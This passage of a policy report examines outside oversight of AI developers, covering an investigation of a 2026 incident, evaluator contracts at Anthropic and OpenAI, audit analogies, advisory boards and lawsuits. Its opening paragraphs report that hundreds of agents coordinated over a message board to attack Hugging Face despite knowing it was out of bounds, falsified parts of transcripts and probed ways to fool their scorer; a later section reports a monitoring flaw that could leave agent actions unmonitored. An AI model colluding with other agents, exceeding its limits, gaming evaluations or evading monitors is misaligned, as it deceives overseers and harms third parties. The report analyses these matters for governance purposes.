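They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected a common account that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

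Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on a company's records. The agents were mostly testing ways to fool the scorer and seldom tried to deceive people. The investigators did not see an agent successfully alter the original records. Future evaluators will still have to ask both whether the company selected the evidence they see and whether a model could have edited the evidence about itself.

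The agreement with OpenAI left large parts of the incident out of scope. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), these included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also could not examine the events in training since May or what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July. They could therefore say very little about OpenAI's conduct, although they could say a good deal about the agents' behavior.

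OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also changed some emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. Such changes are normal when a subject reviews a draft, and readers at least knew about them. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

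A more thorough inquiry would need more than six days and a set of transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. They could then remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. A company would have to agree to most of this before an incident, because afterwards it would be consulting lawyers and trying to protect its reputation.

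### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters described Anthropic's arrangements on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms announced by OpenAI and Apollo Research, one of the four.

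| Term | Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic, middle tier | Anthropic, highest tier | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | None named | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Access | Enough for one narrow investigation | More information | Company hardware, office space, and systems roughly like those its risk assessors use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, and some staff |
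| Exclusions | Matters outside the investigation | Not reported | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and material that OpenAI withholds |
| Publication | With Anthropic's approval | Without approval | Without approval | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what staff told it |
| Redaction | Part of the approval | Evaluator can dispute it publicly | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
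| Funding | Not reported | Not reported | METR's own funds | METR takes no money from AI companies; not reported for the others |
| Termination | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Apollo's pilot lasts four months; early termination not reported |

The organisations at OpenAI have separate jobs:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
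- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro.

METR's assignment comes closest to what was missing before the Hugging Face attack, because it concerns training itself. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run, but it can't decide to look at a different one, and the agents that caused the trouble in July came from experiments that few people were watching.

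None of these terms lets an evaluator hold back a model. OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its safety cases, the documents that research teams need before an agent experiment can start. A bad finding could therefore lead an approver to refuse the next safety case, which would give the evaluators some indirect power. That power would be stronger if approvers had to wait for the evaluators' view and explain in writing any decision to go against it.

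An evaluator who depends on the company for access has reason to avoid offending it, so the termination terms matter. OpenAI can end its relationship with Apollo after four months by not renewing it. A contract could reduce the pressure by fixing the length of the engagement in advance, letting the evaluator finish and publish work already under way, and requiring the company to explain any early termination publicly.

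### What happens when an employee wants to talk

OpenAI's most restrictive term lets Apollo speak only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

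Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher at Larkfield, works under the same rule. She knows that a colleague switched off monitoring of a training run for a weekend, but she isn't on the list. If she tells the evaluators, Larkfield learns that she wanted to talk. After OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, an employee in her position might well keep quiet. The rule protects secrets, but it also excludes the people most likely to know what the evaluators have missed.

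Even if Ruth is on the list, Apollo's terms let the evaluators publish what she says only if the company confirms it in a formal statement or they have independent proof. There is a case for this rule, since an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to withdraw. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that the monitoring had been off.

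METR proposed better terms in October. Developers would let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator can promise to keep a source's name from the company and still let the company check the written report for trade secrets, so private interviews need not lead to uncontrolled leaks.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

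In September, Altman pledged to give assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

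OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which may be true. An outsider who can inspect unfinished versions of a model and its training data can see far more than one who tests the released product.

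Still, the critics are right that an evaluator who needs permission to talk to a colleague lacks employee-like access, since few employees need it. Mowshowitz largely agrees, though he welcomes the programme and praises the choice of organisations. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later commitment made at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. The lesson for critics is to get the terms of a promise in writing while the company still wants credit for making it.

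Anthropic came closer, at least with METR. But because model architecture is off limits, METR could notice that a model was writing down less of its reasoning without being able to find out why.

### The struggle over publication

Evaluators got better terms in October than they had been offered weeks before, and two reporters' sources partly explain why. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters published its story early the next week, and Anthropic announced METR's terms on 15 October.

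The timing doesn't show that the reporting changed the terms, since the talks were already progressing. Anthropic also disputed the description, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods and conclusions, and that it reserved approval rights only for new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

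The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' sources described proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and to stop an evaluator at one developer from working at another at the same time. Few people can do this work, so the second proposal would make evaluators harder to find. It would also limit their chance to compare two companies, which helps them tell whether a practice is normal or unusually careless. METR, for example, now works with both companies.

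OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI escorted both on site. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

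This arrangement did produce repairs, so a secret evaluation can still be useful. A company that wants to fix its software may even learn more from evaluators who don't have to write everything for publication. But the arrangement is a weaker check on a company that doesn't want to fix something. Someone outside needs to know that a serious fault exists and whether the company has repaired it, even if the details stay private.

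### Who pays, and what else they sell

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which together would be about $400 million a year. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

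On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make an evaluator independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that nothing it receives should depend on its findings.

Accenture has trouble meeting the second of these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025. Accenture also makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. A damning report on Claude could therefore lose Accenture customers as well as an evaluation contract, even if Anthropic never mentioned that risk.

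In Accenture's favour, it knows how large organisations use AI and can hire much faster than a non-profit. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make it less dependent on Anthropic, though perhaps more dependent on the industry. Anthropic itself said funding should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

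The other evaluators have ties too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address its personal connections. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its work there looks a lot like contracting.

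Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list less visible conflicts of interest. An assessor may still own shares in a former employer, rely on one company for most of its contracts, or have staff who hope for a job with the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. An evaluator that publishes its income and its staff's shareholdings at least lets others judge such risks.

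### The factory auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory normally hires a private auditor, who reports to the state's pollution regulator. In a large experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test what happens when some factories no longer choose or pay their auditors.

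They followed 473 factories for two years. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

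Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their training and equipment were the same under both, so the terms of the job made the difference. An AI company that defends its evaluator by praising the staff's integrity therefore answers only part of the objection.

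The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator could order them to close and have their water and electricity cut off.

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into it in proportion to the computing power they use, and an outside body could choose the evaluators. Random assignment would help even with only a few to choose from. Suppose five organisations are qualified to evaluate Larkfield, and one of them is lenient. If Larkfield chooses, it can have the lenient one every year. If an outside body draws lots, the chance that Larkfield gets it three years in a row is:

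(1/5) × (1/5) × (1/5) = 1/125

The lenient organisation would also have less reason to be lenient, since it couldn't win more work that way.

Checking accuracy would be much harder. Honest evaluators of an AI model may disagree about what to measure, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Alex Mallen of Redwood also told NPR that making test results meaningful outside the settings tested is very difficult. One partial substitute is to plant known faults in a copy of a model and see which evaluators find them. That would measure skill at finding faults somebody had already thought of, which is useful but not quite the skill Hugging Face needed.

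The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made the first three together. A pool without random checks might achieve much less. A pool would also lack the backing of a regulator with the power to shut the factory, which the auditors in Gujarat had.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the government staff who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that examiners at large banks work in teams, rotate, and follow procedures established over decades.

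The numbers are less one-sided than he suggests. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 110 examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 per examiner. Anthropic has about 5,600 employees, based on LinkedIn, or roughly 930 for each of METR's six, which is a better ratio than the bank examiners had.

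But the number of employees is a poor measure of how much work is done at an AI company. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent 70,000 messages in less than a week, and three investigators needed AI to sort through them. Krell's better point is that six people with the same access as employees will also receive the same large volume of documents, and will spend much of their time keeping up with it. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

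A large team doesn't guarantee much either. Examiners were embedded at JPMorgan when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion in 2012, but according to the *New York Times*, none was stationed in the unit that made the trades. An embedded team may benefit more from being free to choose which units it works in than from having ten more people.

The comparison is weakest on legal powers. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse to let them in or make them leave. The examiners can inspect any of its records and question its officers under oath. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has none of these powers.

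Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Federal rules keep bank examination reports confidential, so the public rarely learns what the examiners found. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly criticised the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR faulted for its sample size and framing, among other things.

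That review is good evidence that METR will criticize a company it works with. But Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to proceed. A bank regulator with the same doubts could have required a better analysis before the bank expanded the relevant business. METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report in November, so Anthropic at least had to expect that someone would read its next argument closely.

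Regulators with legal power over a company can still become too deferential to it. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. METR's staff also work in the offices of the company they examine, so METR would be wise to rotate them, whoever was right in Segarra's case.

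### What is voluntary and what the law requires

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, lets each company choose who examines it, and doesn't oblige a company to stop anything after a bad finding. It seems to have had some influence, since ITPro reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing the November agreements.

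A company that breaks its promise could still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has opened an inquiry into the leading AI developers. If a company advertised independent audits and then hid the results, the commission might have a case. The case would take months or years, and the commission could more readily punish the company for deceiving customers than for any danger the audits had found.

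State legislators have begun to deal with audits directly:

- Illinois SB 315 would take the choice of whether to have an audit away from the largest developers. It makes an independent audit a legal duty.
- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, relied on private bodies approved by the state. A developer could volunteer for certification and gain some protection from lawsuits.
- California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, concerned the auditors. They would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by them.

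A bad finding has different consequences under each of these measures. Under a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois, the auditor documents a failure, and the state then has to decide whether to seek a penalty or go to court. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, the state may never hear of the failure, just as Gujarat's regulator rarely heard of failures. Under the original SB 813, a developer that failed could lose its certificate and legal protection but keep selling the model. AB 1405 could put a dishonest auditor out of business without affecting any model.

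An audit law also needs a standard other than the company's own safety framework, because the company can make that framework vaguer. Something like the Hugging Face incident, which took two months from the first note to the attack, could begin and end between annual audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed several companies' most capable internal models, and how the companies used them, on a schedule independent of any release. The companies approved which non-public facts it could include.

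The European Union comes closest to giving a bad finding the consequences it had in Gujarat. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Koivula and Tlaie write that the code of practice accompanying the Act requires independent assessments in some circumstances.

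A model can be recalled only if somebody has put it on the market. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was running only inside OpenAI, and lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers such a model. An evaluator who found the message board in May could have told OpenAI, and perhaps the Commission, but there might have been nobody outside the company with clear power to stop the training run.

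## Assess critics who have no access

Most of an AI developer's critics have never seen its training runs or internal messages. They campaign, report the news, bring lawsuits or sit on outside boards, and learn about a model from what the developer publishes and what goes wrong. Legislatures have long relied on complaints from people in a similar position, and political scientists have studied when that works.

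### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress goes looking for problems by examining a sample of what the agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let outsiders complain, and steps in when they do.

Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting its duty. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress rationally preferred alarms to patrols, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that the people who complain do the work of finding things out, and that an agency that expects complaints may behave better to avoid them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) points out that patrols also win few votes, while an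 alarm makes headlines.

Evaluators with access can regularly examine a developer's systems, but critics without access can only raise alarms. An alarm works only if the harm is visible, someone can complain, and an authority has to respond. If a factory leaks red dye into a river, for example, anglers see it and call the environment agency, which has to send an inspector. But the factory can keep polluting if the leak is colourless, nobody fishes there, or the agency is free to ignore the complaint.

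Which problems get reported also depends on who is complaining. Cameron and Gordon describe research by the economist Canice Prendergast on complaints that come from only one side. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but never when the mark is too high. Similarly, a customer will complain if a model refuses a harmless question, but not if it helps him break into a bank. A developer that listens only to its users will therefore hear more about excessive safeguards than about weak ones.

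Critics who object too often can be ignored even when they are right. Suppose one of ten new models is dangerous. A group that objects to all ten is right 10% of the time, while a group that objects to two, including the dangerous one, is right 50% of the time. A regulator that can investigate only when an objection has at least a one-in-four chance of being right will ignore the first group, even though that group never misses a dangerous model. But a group needs to know something about each model to be selective.

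Cameron and Gordon add that listeners must be able to verify an alarm with almost no effort, or its target can dismiss it as fake. They were writing about elections, where a challenger can point to the incumbent's voting record. A campaigner who suspects that a developer's unreleased model is deceiving its monitors usually has no such record to point to.

### When a model never leaves the company

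Outsiders are good at noticing harm from products in use. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the other 456. The 5% probably understates what companies catch, because a fault that a company finds and quietly fixes may never enter the records. But outsiders can't observe a model that runs only inside the company.

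Public databases don't fill the gap because they mostly track media reports and public disclosures, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Developers decide most of what these databases can track. In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. OpenAI said it was working on one.

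Using a model only internally also removes most of the people who could complain about it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of warnings under the EU's AI Act: a scientific panel, whistleblowers, citizens, and companies that build products on somebody else's model. No such companies build on an internal model, and citizens won't know it exists. The panel can issue an alert only if it learns of the danger, so much depends on whistleblowers.

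An employee can help a regulator much as a dissenting judge helps the US Supreme Court. The court can't closely examine every decision by the three-judge panels below it, but it can use dissents from judges who share its views to choose which decisions to examine. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller made this argument about judges in 1998, and Cameron and Gordon treat such dissents as fire alarms. Outside critics therefore have a stake in how a developer treats its own staff.

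The authority may also be free not to respond. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the AI Act explicitly directs authorities to intervene, for instance by ordering a recall, only after serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For general-purpose models like OpenAI's, the Act lets the European Commission decide whether to intervene.

Hugging Face was able to raise the alarm in July 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. The agents had been misusing OpenAI's own systems since May, and no outsider had noticed. Stix and colleagues suggest that each developer set up an oversight board with the final say over internal deployment and the freedom to inform selected outsiders. Such a board could raise the alarm when outsiders can't, although the company would still write the document defining the board's powers.

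### Two boards that could only advise

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and discuss issues such as facial recognition. They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

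The council could not have stopped a product, so its influence would have depended on its reputation, and Google had chosen all its members. The employees who got it shut down had more leverage over Google than the council would have had. Google's critics had in effect removed another possible critic, though probably not a strong one.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, got much further with its ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. The board later spent more than a year on a proposal to let a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers. In the spring of 2022, it voted eight to four against the trial.

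A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. He had told the board shortly beforehand, and its members objected. Within days Smith paused the project, and nine of the twelve members resigned.

The resignations embarrassed Axon while reporters were watching, but the members could resign only once. The company later set up a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began to test Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the product the old board had advised against. Barry Friedman, who had been on that board, complained that the public and outside experts had not had enough chance to examine it. The advice had held for six years, and the technology had improved in that time. But the people who had given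 the advice no longer had any formal part in deciding whether it still applied.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. It has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram since late 2020, and Meta has promised to carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly.

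The Oversight Board's funding is unusually secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it can't reclaim the money after a ruling it dislikes. It could still refuse to pay more when the money runs out.

The board can examine only a tiny share of disputes. Users submitted more than 1.1 million appeals by the end of 2021, and the board published 20 decisions that year, or about one for every 55,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's decision in 14 of the 20. The board chooses cases that raise broader questions, but its ruling on one post doesn't automatically settle similar ones.

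Meta has consistently obeyed the board's binding rulings. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had also adopted about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. The board made this count itself, and counted a minor clarification the same as a change that costs Meta money. A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between rulings and recommendations. The board ordered Meta to remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

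In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. In April Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had acted hastily and departed from its normal procedure. The board could still rule on individual posts under the new rules, but it couldn't stop Meta from adopting them. In January 2026 it took up its first case about a permanently disabled account.

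An AI developer could copy the trust and the duty to answer. The binding power would be harder to copy, because Meta loses almost nothing when it restores one post, whereas a ruling against one model might cost a developer billions of dollars. The board's members can also usually read the post they are judging, while a board judging an unreleased model would need the company's test results.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

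Critics without access have had their clearest success over OpenAI's corporate structure. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its charity would give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Critics could read the plan and object to specific parts of it.

OpenAI's outside critics wanted different things. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025 signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the charity in control. Leaders from charities, labour groups and philanthropy formed a coalition and sent California's attorney general 29 pages asking him to investigate whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable obligations, according to techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*. Some in that coalition wanted the charity's assets to go to an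 independent organisation.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its December plan that the campaigners had attacked, which would have ended the charity's control. Elon Musk was also suing to block the restructuring, so the campaigners can't claim all the credit. But OpenAI itself said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

Some campaigners still opposed the revised plan. That September, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked both officials to reject a proposal to give the charity a $100 billion stake. The table compares the campaign's main demands with the final terms of October 2025.

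| Subject | What campaigners asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The charity keeps control of the business | The charity appoints and removes the directors |
| Safety | OpenAI's mission comes before profit | This applies to safety and security decisions, and a committee of the charity's board can halt a release |
| Independence | Separate leadership for the charity | Nearly all its directors also sat on the board of the business at first |
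| Profit | Returns above a fixed limit go to the charity | No limit, and the charity holds about 26% of the business |

The charity lost a substantial benefit when OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profit. OpenAI's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the charity. Suppose a fund invested $10 million in 2019 and its stake grew to $1.5 billion. Under the old rules, the fund would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive $500 million, but now the fund keeps it all. To partly compensate, the charity will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise the enormous sums its work required.

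The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring had all three parts of an effective warning: OpenAI had announced its plan, the campaigners could explain the harm to a charity in terms any lawyer would recognise, and both attorneys general had a duty to protect charitable assets. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could reduce its investment if the company hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. Campaigners against a dangerous model have none of these advantages unless the developer announces the model and needs someone's permission to proceed.

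### OpenAI subpoenas its critics

During the campaign, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group with three full-time employees. Calvin said it demanded private messages about SB 53, then still a bill, which Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a record of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former OpenAI staff.

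Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Musk owns a rival AI company, so the question was reasonable. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that he funded them.

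The question about funding doesn't justify everything OpenAI asked for. It could have asked for records of payments from Musk without asking what Encode had told legislators about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

A three-person group may spend weeks answering a subpoena that took an OpenAI lawyer a few hours to prepare. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. A critic bears these burdens even if it has done nothing wrong and a judge later narrows the request.

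### The Federal Trade Commission demands documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand the kind of documents that campaigners lack. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the investigation began that summer. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, which can lead to civil penalties.

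In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing material and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the FTC also planned to question senior executives. Unlike campaigners, who had to wait for a company to admit to an incident, the FTC can ask for the records.

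The FTC doesn't have to share what it finds with outside critics, or act on it. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. And because the FTC protects consumers, it has a weaker claim over a research model that no customer has used.

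### A lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in California state court. The four nonprofits asked the court to freeze new AI models, which no regulator had done. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) and the Associated Press story *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, in Boston 25 News, both confirm the filing.

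Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds that the order would also cover AI that improves itself without human oversight. Because the order would restrict development as well as deployment, it would apply to models that a company never meant to release, unlike most AI law.

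The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and failing to prevent unauthorised access to other people's computers. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted that kind of loss as sufficient in a 2023 case about a doctors' association.

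Because they lack access, the plaintiffs rely heavily on known incidents and on the companies' own words. They quote executives' estimates of catastrophe and a document Anthropic filed with the securities regulator two days earlier, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that they also cite former employees such as David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the case, said in a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that companies must "match their rhetoric with action". But if candid warnings become evidence in court, lawyers may tell executives to stop giving them, and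 outsiders would lose one of their best sources.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. An executive's belief that future AI could kill everyone doesn't prove that the next model will. California judges can also decline a case under this law if it would require them to set economic policy or do a regulator's job, and freezing an entire industry seems to require both. The court would have to decide what "more capable" means, and someone would have to check the companies' unreleased models. Phil Aroneanu, who heads the Irreplaceable Education Fund, seems to accept this. According to *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, UA.News' summary of an Al Jazeera report, he said a halt would need government inspections and authority to stop prohibited work, so he wants the lawsuit to lead to ongoing government oversight.

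State officials have made similar but narrower requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. In response to Florida, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, not one company. A judge may find it easier to require oversight of one developer than to freeze five. A state also doesn't have to show that it diverted staff from other work.

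If the judge lets the case proceed, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents, even if they never get their freeze. Those documents might help them more than the complaint's most alarming quotations, because the nonprofits could then object to a particular decision.

### Independence, lobbying and donors

Critics without access can say things that employees and evaluators can't, because no developer can fire them, end their access or refuse to renew their contracts. Public Citizen, for example, could sue all five companies at once, which an evaluator hoping to return to OpenAI would be very unlikely to do.

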